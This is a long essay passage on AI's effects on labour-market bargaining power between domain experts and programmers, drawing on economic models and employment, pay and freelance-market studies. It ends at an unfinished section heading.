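Benzell and Myers show that the same tool can first narrow the gap between two people and then widen it. In their model, a job has two tasks, and AI can do one of them. Each person uses AI for that task only if it is better at it than they are. In a simple version,

output = √(skill at the first task × skill at the second task)

Suppose two people build alert systems for a hospital. The work involves two tasks: knowing drug facts, which AI can supply, and judging what suits the hospital. The weaker person has a skill level of 4 at the first task and 1 at the second, while the stronger person has 9 and 4.

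| AI's skill at drug facts | Weaker person's output | Stronger person's output | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 2 | 6 | 4 |
| 9 | 3 | 6 | 3 |
| 16 | 4 | 8 | 4 |
| 25 | 5 | 10 | 5 |

At first, AI helps only the person who knew fewer drug facts, so the stronger person's lead shrinks. Once AI knows more than both of them, it helps both, but the stronger person gains more because she has better judgment, and her lead grows again. Agrawal and colleagues predict the same fall and rise for other reasons. An experiment with an early model and one with a later model could therefore reach opposite conclusions about the same workers. However, the stronger person's lead recovers only in absolute terms. She starts out producing three times as much as the weaker person, and twice as much at every later step.

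The gap can also widen from the start if the more productive person lacks the facts. A hospital manager with excellent judgment (36) and almost no pharmacology (1) produces 6 without AI. An AI with a pharmacology skill of 4 doubles her output to 12 but doesn't help the less productive person, whose pharmacology skill is already 4.

Benzell and Myers assume that people know when AI is better than they are, but the technologists who spoiled good drafts and the shop owners who followed bad advice did not know this. Whether AI helps a beginner therefore also depends on whether the beginner can see its mistakes.

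Mistakes are easy to see in navigation, because the driver can see that a road is closed and the passenger knows whether they have arrived. In customer support, the customer usually says if the problem isn't solved. These tasks are also structured, with a clear goal and a limited range of sensible actions. A Kenyan shop owner has neither of these advantages. After a price cut, she may need weeks to notice that she is losing money, and even then she can't be sure that the cut is the cause.

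The programmer would notice some mistakes but not others. Suppose the system should warn about digitalis when potassium is below 3.4, but AI gives him a threshold of 4.3. Many healthy patients would set off the alert, and doctors would soon complain. If AI gives him 2.4, the system won't warn about some patients in danger, and nobody may notice until one of them is harmed. A pharmacist would probably reject both numbers immediately.

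### What happens as AI makes fewer mistakes

The pharmacist's ability to spot mistakes is worth less if there are fewer to spot. Suppose AI writes 100 rules for an alert system, 5 of them are wrong, and the pharmacist checks them all and finds 4 of the 5. If a better model gets only 1 rule in 200 wrong and she still finds 80% of the mistakes, she has to read 250 rules on average to find one, up from 25.

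Her work could still be worth as much in total if the hospital ordered ten times as many rules, or if a single mistake could kill someone. So the value of domain expertise in checking AI's work depends on whether the amount of work grows faster than the error rate falls. None of these experiments can show whether it does, because each tested one model at one time.

The Kenyan and IG trials also used models far weaker than today's. Candelon and Bojinov expect the limit they found to shift as AI improves. A current model might reject the price cut, or ask about the shop's profit margin before giving advice. Either response would supply some of the judgment that the struggling owners lacked.

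### Competition from neighbouring occupations

The 26 marketing specialists threaten the bargaining power of IG's web analysts more than the 40 technologists do. If AI lets the marketing specialists write nearly as well as the analysts, the company has many more people who can do the analysts' job, and no analyst can demand much more pay than a marketing specialist would accept. This can happen even if AI doesn't enable software developers to write as well.

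The pharmacist may likewise face more competition from nurses and pharmacy assistants than from the programmer. They know what digitalis is for and can recognize a worrying laboratory result, so they can catch many mistakes that a programmer would miss. With AI to fill the gaps in their knowledge, they could write most of the rules. The programmer would still need someone with medical knowledge, but he could choose from a much larger group.

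Autor and Thompson expect something similar among doctors. If AI can diagnose complex conditions, doctors' pay may fall, while nurse practitioners, who are nurses with advanced training, could take on work now reserved for doctors and earn more for it. Patients in rural areas that struggle to attract specialists could get better care.

Rules about who may do the work can delay the replacement of experts, as licensing does for London's taxi drivers. Autor and Thompson expect medical associations to resist giving nurse practitioners more authority. If the associations succeed, doctors could keep much of their bargaining power even after AI has made their knowledge widely available.

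## What has happened to hiring, pay and prices in the most exposed occupations?

If AI has shifted bargaining power from programmers to pharmacists, pharmacists' pay or job prospects should have improved relative to programmers'. A fall in programming jobs alone does not show this. If borrowing becomes expensive and a hospital cancels half its software projects, it needs fewer programmers but also less advice from pharmacists, so neither group gains bargaining power over the other. Bargaining power can also shift without job losses, as in the earlier example, where the programmer lost three quarters of his income but kept working with the pharmacist.

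Most studies of the AI period compare occupations with high and low AI exposure, or young workers with experienced ones, rather than domain experts with workers who have implementation skills. Their results still bear on bargaining power, because workers have worse outside options when few employers are trying to hire them.

### Fewer young workers in exposed jobs

*Canaries in the Coal Mine* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses records from the payroll company ADP to follow between 3.5 and 5 million full-time American employees a month. It sorts occupations into five groups by AI exposure. Between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups and grew by about 10% in the other three. Young workers' employment in the most exposed groups was therefore 19% lower than if it had grown at the same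 rate as in the other three. In July 2025 the gap was 15%.

Experienced workers had no such shortfall. Employment of 35- to 49-year-olds in the two most exposed groups grew by about 10%. Workers aged 22 to 25 make up less than a tenth of the sample, so their shortfall equals only about 1% of all jobs and barely affects total employment.

Firms mostly hired fewer young people rather than dismissing more of them. Young workers in exposed occupations have become less likely to leave their jobs since 2022, as have workers of other ages.

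The shortfall is also concentrated in occupations where people use AI to do tasks for them. Brynjolfsson and colleagues used Anthropic's records of conversations with Claude, which separate requests to complete a task from requests for help with it. Where requests to complete tasks were one standard deviation more common, employment growth among 22- to 25-year-olds was about 10 percentage points lower. Where requests for help were more common, employment growth was no lower among young workers and about 2 points higher among workers in their forties.

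### Firms that adopted AI

*Generative AI as Seniority-Biased Technological Change* (Hosseini and Lichtinger, 2025) comes closer to observing AI use because it compares firms that adopted AI with firms that did not. The version updated in May 2026 combines the LinkedIn résumés of about 65 million workers with job advertisements from more than 280,000 American firms. It counts a firm as an adopter if the firm has advertised for someone to build generative AI into its operations. By March 2025, 10,433 firms had done so, and they made up under 4% of the firms but had about 16% of the workers.

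From 2015 to 2022, junior employment followed the same path at firms that adopted AI and firms that didn't. It then fell at the adopters, to about 9% below the other firms after six quarters. Slower hiring was again the main cause. Senior employment at the adopters kept growing on its earlier trend.

Job advertisements suggest why. After 2023, adopters' advertisements for junior jobs became less likely to list tasks that AI can do, but their advertisements for senior jobs did not. Hosseini and Lichtinger found little sign that employers were giving beginners work that used to require experience, which could happen if AI makes beginners more capable, as in the experiments where beginners gained most. A tool can therefore help the juniors a firm already employs while reducing the number it wants to hire.

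Junior hiring began to fall in early 2023, which is a little strange because AI models could do far less then than they can now. Hosseini and Lichtinger suggest that firms may have stopped hiring for jobs they expected AI to take over soon. If those firms overestimated AI, they may start hiring again. Firms adopting AI may also have cut junior hiring partly to pay for the AI specialists they were advertising for, in which case the fall would overstate how much junior work AI was doing.

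Employers' own accounts are more positive. Kentucky Chamber's *New Report Examines How AI Is Reshaping Entry-Level Hiring* (2026) summarises a Strada Institute for the Future of Work survey of nearly 1,500 executives and senior recruiters. Among employers that had at least explored AI, 46% said they had increased entry-level hiring in 2025 and 13% said they had reduced it.

These figures count employers rather than jobs. If 46 small firms each hire one more graduate and 13 large firms each hire ten fewer, most of the firms have increased hiring, but total graduate hiring has fallen by 84. Growing firms may also be more likely to explore AI. The survey gives good reason to doubt that employers everywhere have stopped hiring beginners, but it doesn't contradict the payroll data.

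### Could something else explain the shortfall?

American interest rates began to rise in March 2022, a few months before ChatGPT appeared, and many firms were about to reverse their pandemic hiring. Brynjolfsson and colleagues therefore checked whether other differences between occupations could account for the pattern. The table shows, in percentage points, how much more slowly employment grew in the most exposed fifth of occupations than in the least exposed fifth.

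| Differences taken into account | Ages 22–25 | Ages 41–49 |
|---|---|---|
| None | −17.9 | +3.1 |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | −17.8 | +2.5 |
| Share of job advertisements offering remote work | −15.2 | +2.1 |
| Share of workers with a college degree | −9.1 | 0.0 |
| All three | −8.0 | +0.8 |

Interest rates make almost no difference. The measure of sensitivity to interest rates is based on rate changes before 2020 and mostly reflects industries that produce goods, so it may miss some of the effect on office work. But Hosseini and Lichtinger reached a similar conclusion with a different test, finding no sign that junior employment at firms that adopted AI reacts differently to unexpected rate changes.

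Over-hiring explains part of the fall. Young people's employment in the most exposed occupations rose by about 13 points relative to the least exposed in the early months of the pandemic, partly because office workers were less likely to lose their jobs. It has since fallen by about 30 points. The first 13 points of that fall reversed the earlier rise, which was complete by late 2022. Over-hiring can't easily explain why the fall then continued for more than three years.

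Another possible cause is a change in American tax law. From 2022, firms could no longer deduct the full cost of developing software in the year they spent the money, which made programmers more expensive to employ. Brynjolfsson and colleagues point out that their estimate barely changes if they leave out computer occupations, and shrinks only slightly if they leave out technology firms. That is good evidence that the tax change did not cause the general pattern, but we can infer little from it about programmers, who may have been hurt by both the tax change and AI.

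Offshoring is a similar problem, because work that people can do from home can often be moved to another country. But offshoring can't fully explain the shortfall, which also appears among exposed workers who must be present, such as bank tellers and receptionists. However, the economists Lambert and Schindler find that remote work accounts for much of the link between AI exposure and employment. Their results may differ because they used online profiles and job advertisements instead of payroll records.

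Allowing for education reduces the estimate the most, by half, and once all three differences are included, the remaining 8 points could be due to chance. Something other than AI may have hurt young graduates, such as poor schooling during the pandemic. But AI may be especially good at what people learn in college, in which case allowing for education removes part of the effect the study is meant to measure.

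The ADP sample also overrepresents large firms and exposed occupations. In a national survey covering 2022 to 2024, the gap between the most and least exposed young workers was only about 2 points, compared with 13 in the payroll data over the same period. Brynjolfsson and colleagues do not claim to have measured what AI caused. AI probably accounts for some of the shortfall, given that the shortfall has widened for so long and appears mainly where AI does the work, but these data leave AI's share very uncertain.

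*1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) reports that in November 2026 the Burning Glass Institute and the group RAISE US estimated that the United States had 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs, across workers of all ages, than it would have had if employment had kept growing as it did from 2005 to 2019. There are about 31.9 million such jobs, compared with 33.4 million on that trend. White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs.

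The larger number depends on the assumption that the old trend would have continued, and its source lists interest rates and the end of pandemic hiring as other possible causes. Burning Glass Institute's *Rough time for office workers* (2026) dates the decline in the main white-collar industries to late 2022, when hardly any firm was using ChatGPT, so AI can't have started it. The estimate also combines missing jobs for experts, such as accountants, with those for implementers, such as data-entry clerks, so it can't show that either group has gained on the other.

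### The same exposure, spread out or concentrated

*Artificial Intelligence and the Labor Market* (Hampole, Papanikolaou and colleagues, 2025) gets closer to comparing two sides of a pair, because it looks at different occupations inside the same firm. A rise in interest rates or a bad year affects the whole firm, so it is less likely to distort the comparison. The study used the résumés of people who develop AI at each firm to identify what the firm uses AI for, then matched those uses with the tasks of the firm's other workers.

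They found that an occupation's share of the firm's workforce fell by about 14.5% over five years where the average exposure of its tasks was one standard deviation higher. The share rose by about 7.5% where the exposure was one standard deviation more concentrated in a few tasks.

Suppose two jobs each consist of five equal tasks. In the first job, AI can do a fifth of every task, and in the second it can do all of one task and none of the others. Average exposure is 20% in both. The worker in the second job can spend the time she saves on the four tasks AI can't do, while the worker in the first has no such task to move to. Hampole and colleagues give the examples of a customer service chatbot, which affects most of what an agent does, and software that files expense reports, which leaves employees free to do everything else.

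Firms that adopt AI may also be unusual in other ways, so Hampole and colleagues looked at the universities from which each firm had traditionally recruited. If those universities later produced many AI graduates, the firm could adopt AI more cheaply for reasons unrelated to its own prospects. Firms that adopted AI for this reason grew faster, and their growth made up for most of the jobs lost in exposed occupations. Business, financial and engineering occupations still lost nearly 2% of their share of employment over five years.

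The data run from 2010 to 2023, so they mostly concern older kinds of AI. The sizes of these effects may not apply to coding agents, but the reasoning probably does. If a senior engineer spends most of her week on design and talking to the pharmacists, a coding agent's effect is concentrated in a small part of her job, while for a junior who spends almost the whole week writing and correcting code, it is spread across the job.

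### What protects experienced workers?

Experienced workers may be doing better because they know more about their field, or just because they already have a job. Firms that want to shrink usually find it easier to stop hiring than to dismiss people, and both hiring and departures have slowed across the American economy since 2022. This must account for some of the difference between young and old workers. But reluctance to dismiss people can't explain why employment of 35- to 49-year-olds grew in exposed occupations. Starting pay also rose slightly faster for older people hired into those occupations than for older people hired elsewhere. Employers therefore seem to be seeking out experienced workers as well as keeping the ones they have.

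Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that AI replaces codified knowledge, learned from textbooks and written procedures, and complements tacit knowledge, learned through practice. They scored each occupation on its reliance on both. Employment of young workers grew more slowly in occupations that relied more on codified knowledge, and employment of experienced workers grew faster in occupations that relied more on tacit knowledge. Only the result for experienced workers remains after controlling for education.

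This divides domain expertise into textbook knowledge and tacit knowledge learned on the job. Textbooks give the potassium level at which digitalis becomes dangerous, so a pharmacist who offers a hospital little more than such facts has the kind of knowledge that AI seems to replace. But a pharmacist learns from working with doctors that they will ignore an alert about the volume of fluid, and why. Programmers have tacit knowledge too, as Naur's first group did of its compiler, so these results don't favour pharmacists over programmers.

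Experience also protects some workers less than others. In occupations where fewer than 30% of workers have a degree, the gap between exposed and unexposed jobs extends to workers up to age 30. An experienced receptionist may know her job well and still lose it to AI if most of what she knows is easy to replace.

### Programmers and the people who direct them

The number of new graduates hired by the largest technology companies has fallen by more than half since 2019, according to research by the investment firm SignalFire cited in CareerForce's *Rethinking First Rung*. Graduates now make up 7% of these companies' hires, down from 15% before the pandemic. If the number of graduates hired fell by close to half, total hiring has hardly changed, and experienced people have taken the places that used to go to graduates. The comparison starts in 2019, so some of the fall came before generative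 AI.

Young developers' pay has not fallen in the same way. In the ADP data, pay for developers aged 22 to 25 grew somewhat faster after ChatGPT appeared than pay for older developers, though the difference has since narrowed. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that firms may mainly have stopped hiring the lowest-paid juniors. Suppose a firm would have hired five young developers at $70,000, $70,000, $80,000, $90,000 and $90,000. If it hires only the three highest-paid, average pay rises from $80,000 to almost $87,000 without anybody getting a raise.

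If programmers have lost bargaining power to the people who direct them, those people should be doing better. Upwork (2025) reported growing demand for project management and quality assurance in September 2025, as clients tried to deal with careless AI output. Project managers direct programmers, but programmers often do quality assurance themselves, and neither job requires domain expertise like a pharmacist's. Demand may therefore have moved from junior programmers to senior ones who can check and organise software work, without benefiting domain experts such as pharmacists.

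### Why has pay changed so little?

Brynjolfsson and colleagues find little difference in base pay growth between exposed and unexposed jobs, among either younger or older workers. Base pay leaves out bonuses and shares, which matter most in well-paid exposed jobs such as software. Among people who stayed with the same firm, pay grew a little more slowly in exposed jobs, but the difference was small compared with the change in employment.

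Starting pay should be a better guide to bargaining power, because employers rarely cut the pay of existing staff but can offer a new recruit less. Among young recruits, starting pay has no obvious relationship with AI exposure. But if firms now hire only the best applicants, they are getting better workers for the same starting pay, and someone of a given ability would be earning less than before.

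Denmark has better records, and *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2026) linked its official data on jobs and earnings to large surveys of chatbot use. Most employers in exposed occupations had introduced chatbots, and workers reported being more productive. Yet the study found no effect on earnings or hours two years after ChatGPT came out, and ruled out effects larger than 2%. Employers had instead reorganised tasks and added new ones, such as checking AI output.

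The Danish workers who adopted chatbots were also moving into better-paid occupations, though too few had moved to raise average earnings. Such moves matter for bargaining even before they affect the average. An accountant who could get a better-paid job because she uses AI well has a better outside option, and she may get a raise without leaving.

U.S. studies disagree about how AI affects pay. *The (Short-Term) Effects of Large Language Models on Unemployment and Earnings* (2025) finds that earnings rose in occupations more exposed to language models. *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market* (Edlich and Slok, 2026) finds a 6.7% decline in real wage growth where people use AI most, with no effect on employment. It estimates that 5.8 million workers lose $28 billion a year, or about $4,800 each. The loss falls mainly on the lowest-paid quarter of workers, with no clear effect on top earners.

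The studies may disagree partly because they measure exposure differently. Edlich and Slok, who work for the investment firm Apollo, use records of what people do with Claude, while many other studies use estimates of what AI could do. Edlich and Slok's result is the opposite of the one in the payroll data, where employment changed but pay did not. It would be unwise to rely on either pay result until more studies agree.

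Small changes in pay can accompany quite different effects on bargaining power. Under the outside-option principle, a programmer's bargaining position can weaken without lowering his pay at first. Brynjolfsson and colleagues, citing Autor and Thompson, also suggest that raises in jobs that lose their easy tasks may be offsetting pay cuts in jobs that lose their hard ones.

### What freelancers can charge

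Brookings' *Is generative AI a job killer* points out that freelance markets should show changes earlier than ordinary employment, because employment contracts are rigid. *Who Is AI Replacing* found that job posts for writing and coding on a large freelance platform fell by 21% relative to posts for manual work within eight months of ChatGPT's release. Lysyakov and Viswanathan found that after image-generating AI arrived, weaker designers left one design marketplace, while stronger ones moved to more complex projects.

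Fewer job posts mean more competition for each one. *Human Capital, AI, and Labor Commoditization* (Siddiq and Zhang, 2026) examines what clients now look for when they choose a freelancer, using 2.26 million contracts won by 49,610 freelancers on Upwork between January 2021 and March 2026. For each quarter, Siddiq and Zhang built a model that uses a freelancer's description of herself, her education and past employment, her reputation on the platform, and her hourly rate to predict how many contracts she will get.

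They then worked out how much each kind contributes to the prediction. Suppose a typical freelancer gets 2 contracts. For a particular translator, the model predicts 3 from her reputation alone, 2.4 from her price alone, and 3.8 from both. Her reputation raises the prediction by 1 contract if it is added first and by 1.4 if it is added after price, so its contribution is the average, 1.2. Her price contributes 0.6 by the same method, and the two contributions add up to the full difference between 2 and 3.8.

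The table shows how these contributions changed after ChatGPT's release in the most exposed kinds of work, compared with work that AI can't do. Each figure is a percentage of contracts. The parts don't add up exactly because the model's predictions aren't perfect.

| | Whole period after ChatGPT | April 2025 to March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Self-description | −2.8% | −3.9% |
| Education and employment | −2.4% | −3.2% |
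| Reputation | −2.9% | −3.5% |
| Price | +1.1% | +1.8% |
| Actual change in contracts | −7.0% | −9.6% |

Siddiq and Zhang conclude that clients give less weight to signs of skill and more to price, and that the change is still growing. They call this commoditization, because clients treat freelancers more like interchangeable goods. If AI lets a mediocre copywriter produce nearly the same text as an excellent one, a client has little reason to pay more for the excellent one.

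Part of the result may come from the method. A mention of Spanish contracts in a profile indicates that its owner is a translator, as well as how good she is. If clients need fewer translators, such words will predict fewer contracts, even if clients care as much about quality as before. Siddiq and Zhang note that the fall in demand could have appeared under any of the four headings, and that it is spread evenly across the three signs of skill. But a translator's field is obvious from her description, employment history and past contracts, and much less so from her price, so one would expect an even spread whether clients cared less about quality or only needed fewer translators.

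Two further tests are more convincing. Freelancers with strong signs of skill used to get more work than others, and this advantage shrank more in exposed fields. Work also moved from expensive freelancers to cheaper ones more quickly in those fields.

The average rate clients pay can fall even if no freelancer lowers hers. Suppose half of all translation jobs go to people who charge $60 an hour and half to people who charge $30, so clients pay $45 on average. If the cheaper group's share rises to 60%, the average falls to $42, and the more expensive translators have less work. Siddiq and Zhang have each freelancer's advertised rate only from March 2026, and argue that rates change little over time. Their data also leave out freelancers who closed their accounts before then, some of whom may have done worst.

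Clients might be putting less weight on skill because they can no longer see it. An application that took an hour to write used to show that the applicant was capable and interested, but AI can now write one in seconds. Galdin and Silbert (2025) simulated a freelance market in which written applications no longer reveal ability. Employers in the simulation hired the most able fifth of workers 19% less often and the least able fifth 14% more often. This can't fully explain what happened on Upwork, where education, past jobs and clients' ratings also lost weight even though they are harder to fake. The consequence for an excellent freelancer is much the same whether clients don't need her extra skill or can't see it, because she can't charge more for it in either case.

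Freelancers' experience therefore seems to have lost value while employees' experience kept it. An earlier study of Upwork by Hui and colleagues also found larger losses among top freelancers. If general knowledge of a field protected experienced employees, it should protect experienced freelancers too. Employees may instead benefit from what they know about their employer, such as how its old software works and whom to ask when it fails. Freelance projects are also smaller and easier to specify, so they leave less room for judgment. Either way, a pharmacist who knows her own hospital's doctors and records may be in a stronger position than one who sells general pharmacy advice to many hospitals.

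### Translators

Translators need both language skills and subject knowledge. A legal translator, for example, must know enough law to tell when a literal translation would change what a contract requires. AI can supply most of the language skills, so legal translators' pay should show whether their knowledge of the law has become more valuable.

Translation is the most exposed work in Siddiq and Zhang's data. Its score of 0.8 means a language model could at least halve the time needed for 80% of the tasks without lowering quality. Accounting scores 0.20 and photography 0.02. Legal translation scores the same 0.8 as the most exposed translation work, so a legal translator's knowledge of law does not lower the exposure score.

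Siddiq and Zhang estimated the 7% fall in contracts by fitting a straight line through all kinds of work and reading off its value at the most exposed end, so the figure doesn't directly measure translators either. If the effect of AI rises steeply once it can do nearly the whole job, translators will have lost much more than 7%.

Even if subject knowledge protects legal translators, they may face more competition from bilingual lawyers. A lawyer who used to translate too slowly to make it worthwhile can now correct an AI draft, and she knows more law than most translators. Clients would still pay for legal knowledge, but could buy it from more people.

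### Founders

Two people who start a company must agree on how much of it each will own, so their bargain is unusually easy to observe. In the earlier example, a coding agent cut the programmer's share from half to a quarter or less. If technical founders began to receive smaller shares of companies that depend on knowledge of another field, that would be much more direct evidence of a shift in bargaining power than any of the employment figures.

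The evidence on who joins start-ups does not obviously favour the pharmacist. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite recent research suggesting that companies built around AI from the start employ fewer people, but that those people are more technical and more senior. Teams would be smaller if founders could do without some of their partners and staff, but one would not expect them to be more technical if domain experts were replacing programmers. Companies that build AI products obviously need technical people, though, so a company selling alert systems to hospitals would be a better test.

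The growth in solo launches on Product Hunt, described earlier, can't settle the question either, because the count doesn't show how many founders are domain experts, such as pharmacists, who no longer need a programmer, and how many are programmers who think they no longer need a domain expert.

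## How much of the gain goes to employers, customers and AI suppliers?

Even if coding agents have weakened programmers' bargaining power, domain experts such as pharmacists have not necessarily gained as much as programmers lost. Most experts and implementers are employees, so any saving goes first to their employer, who may have to pass it on to customers or to the company that sells the AI.

Suppose a company sells alert systems to hospitals for $100,000 each. For each system, it pays a pharmacist $30,000 and a programmer $40,000, spends $20,000 on everything else and keeps $10,000. A coding agent then takes over $25,000 worth of the programmer's work for a $5,000 fee. The table shows where the $20,000 saving could go, in thousands of dollars.

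| | Pharmacist | Programmer | Company's profit | Hospital's saving | AI supplier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the agent | 30 | 40 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| The company has no close rivals | 30 | 15 | 30 | 0 | 5 |
| Rivals use the agent too and cut their prices | 30 | 15 | 10 | 20 | 5 |
| A single supplier sells such an agent | 30 | 15 | 10 | 0 | 25 |

The programmer loses the same amount each time, and the pharmacist gains nothing. The pharmacist could ask for more if she might leave and build systems on her own with the agent, but she would also need customers and access to patient records.

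### Why employers automate well-paid work

Employers have a particular reason to automate jobs that pay rents. The hospital programmer described at the start earns $60 an hour and could earn $50 at a bank. If an agent could replace him for $55 an hour, the hospital would save $5 and he would lose $10. Together they would be $5 an hour worse off, because the hospital would be spending $55 to free a worker whose time is worth $50 elsewhere. If the hospital paid him only $50, the agent would cost more than he does.

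Acemoglu and Restrepo (2025), in *Automation and Rent Dissipation*, looked for this pattern in American data from 1980 to 2016. They don't count higher pay for specialised skills or unpleasant work as a rent. Among workers of similar backgrounds, automation reduced pay most between the 70th and 95th percentiles, where one would expect to find workers whose jobs pay rents. Workers exposed to automation also moved out of jobs that people rarely quit and industries that pay similar workers more. The jobs they lost had paid, on average, about 35% more than their time was worth elsewhere.

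By this estimate, automation caused 52% of the growth in pay inequality between groups of American workers since 1980, and lost rents account for about a fifth of that. It also suggests that much of the potential gain went to nobody. Automation saved enough to raise productivity by 3% over the period, but firms cancelled out 60–90% of this by automating work that people could have done at a lower real cost.

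Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson, writing for The Hamilton Project (2026), point out that a firm may choose a technology that lowers total output if it increases the owners' share enough to leave them better off. They think this is one reason firms invest too little in "pro-worker" AI, which makes workers' expertise more useful. Gans, in *wtf is pro worker ai*, doubts that anyone can tell from their paper what pro-worker AI is, but their point about employers' incentives doesn't depend on the definition.

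The waste depends on pay being hard to change. If the programmer can offer to work for $54, the hospital will keep him rather than waste money on the agent, though he still loses $6 of his $10 rent. A pharmacist and a programmer who negotiate their own fee can reach such a deal more easily than an employer and an employee whose pay follows a company scale. Acemoglu and Restrepo's data end in 2016, so their estimates describe robots and older software, and the size of the effect may be quite different for coding agents.

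### When AI makes careful work more expensive

AI can also change what an employer offers for work that a person still does. *Toward a Bad Job Economy* (Fahn, Li and Sun, 2026) models an employer who can see whether the work turned out well but not how hard the employee tried.

Suppose a pharmacist writes alert rules that are worth $1,000 a day to a hospital if they are good and nothing otherwise. The rules are always good when she works carefully, but good on only 80% of days when she makes a minimal effort. She would want $200 a day to make up for the strain of careful work and $100 for minimal effort. If the hospital pays her only for good rules, careful work raises her chance of being paid by 20 percentage points. That has to make up for $100 of extra strain, so careful work is worth her while only if the pay for good rules is at least $500 a day.

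Fahn and colleagues call this a good job. The hospital can also offer a bad job, in which it accepts minimal effort and pays just enough to keep her from leaving.

AI now makes both minimal and careful work easier, but it helps more with minimal work. The cost of minimal effort falls from $100 to $50, and the cost of careful work from $200 to $190. Being careful therefore costs her an extra $140, and the hospital has to pay at least $700 to make it worthwhile. Whether it pays that much depends on her outside option, which is the value to her of a day's work elsewhere, minus the cost of the effort.

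| Outside option | Job before AI | Daily pay | Hospital's average profit | Job with AI | Daily pay | Hospital's average profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $100 | Bad | $200 | $600 | Bad | $150 | $650 |
| $225 | Good | $500 | $500 | Bad | $275 | $525 |
| $275 | Good | $500 | $500 | Bad | $325 | $475 |
| $475 | Good | $675 | $325 | Good | $700 | $300 |

A pharmacist with a strong outside option keeps a good job and gets a raise. A pharmacist whose outside option is $225 loses a good job, and the hospital gains a little. If her outside option is $275, both lose, but the hospital can't easily stop her from using a chatbot at home or on her phone. Fahn and colleagues cite a survey in which about 40% of firms had bought official subscriptions to language models, while many more had employees who used their own AI tools for work.

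The model assumes that AI saves more effort on adequate work than on careful work. The early experiments, in which beginners gained the most, are consistent with this, but an AI system that reliably caught careless mistakes could have the opposite effect. Employers can also use AI to watch their staff, and Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson warn that managers who can enforce effort this way have less reason to share profits. The pharmacist would then lose her rent even if her job still required careful work.

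### What an AI supplier can charge

A company that builds alert systems needs 10 hours of a pharmacist's time at $60 an hour and 40 hours of a programmer's at $50 an hour for each set of rules, or $2,600 in all. If an AI agent can replace the programmer completely, the company will pay up to $2,000 per set of rules for it. A supplier with no competitors can charge almost that much.

Athey and Scott Morton (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence, Competition, and Welfare*, add that the limit on what an AI supplier can charge falls as more companies adopt AI. Suppose the displaced programmers crowd into other work and their pay drops to $30 an hour. A company could then hire them again and spend $1,800 on a set of rules, so the supplier can charge no more than $1,200. The programmers' lack of better-paid work therefore protects the company from its AI supplier. Customers may get the remaining $800,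 which comes entirely from the fall in programmers' pay.

The supplier can also charge a subscription on top of a fee for each use. In Athey and Scott Morton's model, the highest usage fee that companies will accept is

usage fee = W × (F / (F + A))^(1/(σ − 1)) − E

If work costs a company $1,800 without AI and the remaining human work costs $600 with AI, the company would pay a usage fee of up to $1,200 when there is no subscription. A subscription lowers that limit by an amount that depends on σ, a number that is higher when customers switch more readily between competing products. If σ is 3 and the subscription equals the company's other fixed costs, the limit falls to about $670. A regulator who capped only the usage fee would therefore leave the supplier free to raise the subscription.

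High AI prices don't bring programmers' jobs back, because companies keep using AI as long as the price is below the most they will pay. High AI prices also raise the prices of products that programmers buy. Athey and Scott Morton call this combination of lost jobs and higher prices "double harm". It is worst in a country that imports its AI, because the supplier's profits go abroad.

This result is theoretical, and AI suppliers do not seem to have that much market power in 2026. In September, the research group Epoch AI estimated in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score was falling about 13-fold a year. Companies can also use open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. In December, Sebastian Raschka calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* that the best of these was only about three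 months behind the best closed models available to the public.

Competition from an open-weight model greatly lowers the most a supplier can charge. Suppose a company used to spend $2,000 on a piece of work and can now run an open-weight model for $200, plus $100 to correct its extra mistakes. No supplier can then charge the company more than $300 for a better model. The rest of the saving goes to the company, or to its customers if it has close competitors.

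I would not count on AI prices staying low. Athey and Scott Morton note that a single bottleneck, such as chips or the office software people use to reach AI, can keep prices high even when there are many models. A company whose records and procedures are all in one supplier's product may find it expensive to switch to a cheaper supplier. Even if prices fall, companies can spend more on AI in total if they buy better models and use them more.

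### Owning what both skills need

The pharmacist and the programmer can do nothing for a hospital that won't let them see its patient records. In *Property Rights and the Nature of the Firm*, Oliver Hart and John Moore (1990) treat ownership as the right to keep others from using something, and show how this right affects bargaining. They divide the proceeds by imagining the parties arriving in every possible order and giving each party the average of what it adds when it arrives.

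Suppose the pharmacist and the programmer can earn $100,000 together and $60,000 alone, but only with access to the records. Their rule gives these results.

| Who controls the records | Pharmacist | Programmer | Outside company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pharmacist | $80,000 | $20,000 | – |
| Programmer | $20,000 | $80,000 | – |
| Outside company | $23,300 | $23,300 | $53,300 |
| Outside company, after a coding agent raises what the pharmacist can earn alone to $90,000 | $28,300 | $13,300 | $58,300 |

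The outside company gets more than half, though it has no skill in pharmacy or programming. When the coding agent becomes available, the programmer loses $10,000, and the pharmacist and the company each get $5,000 of it.

Ownership also affects who makes the effort to learn. The pharmacist has less reason to spend the time needed to understand one hospital's records if somebody else can later shut her out or take most of the benefit.

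David Teece's *Profiting from Technological Innovation* (1986) reached a similar conclusion about inventors. The British company EMI developed the CT scanner but lost out to competitors with better sales and service networks, and left the business within eight years of entering the American market. Teece argued that when others can easily copy an invention, the profit tends to go to whoever owns the other things customers need. Coding agents make software easier to copy. If a rival can reproduce the pharmacist's alert system in a week, the company with the hospital contracts and a support team has the advantage, even if her rules are better.

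A professional licence is a different kind of asset because an employer can't buy it from its holder. Doctors' licences, for example, can keep nurse practitioners who use AI from taking over some of the doctors' work. The American Medical Association has for decades resisted expanding nurse practitioners' role, and Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson propose loosening the rules.

But doctors also depend on whoever pays for treatment, so their licences don't give them full control. Government insurance programmes paid 43% of the $4.9 trillion that Americans spent on health care in 2023. Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson suggest that these programmes could pay for care by nurse practitioners who use AI tools. That would move some bargaining power from doctors to nurse practitioners without any change in what either group knows.

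### Experts who sell what they know to AI developers

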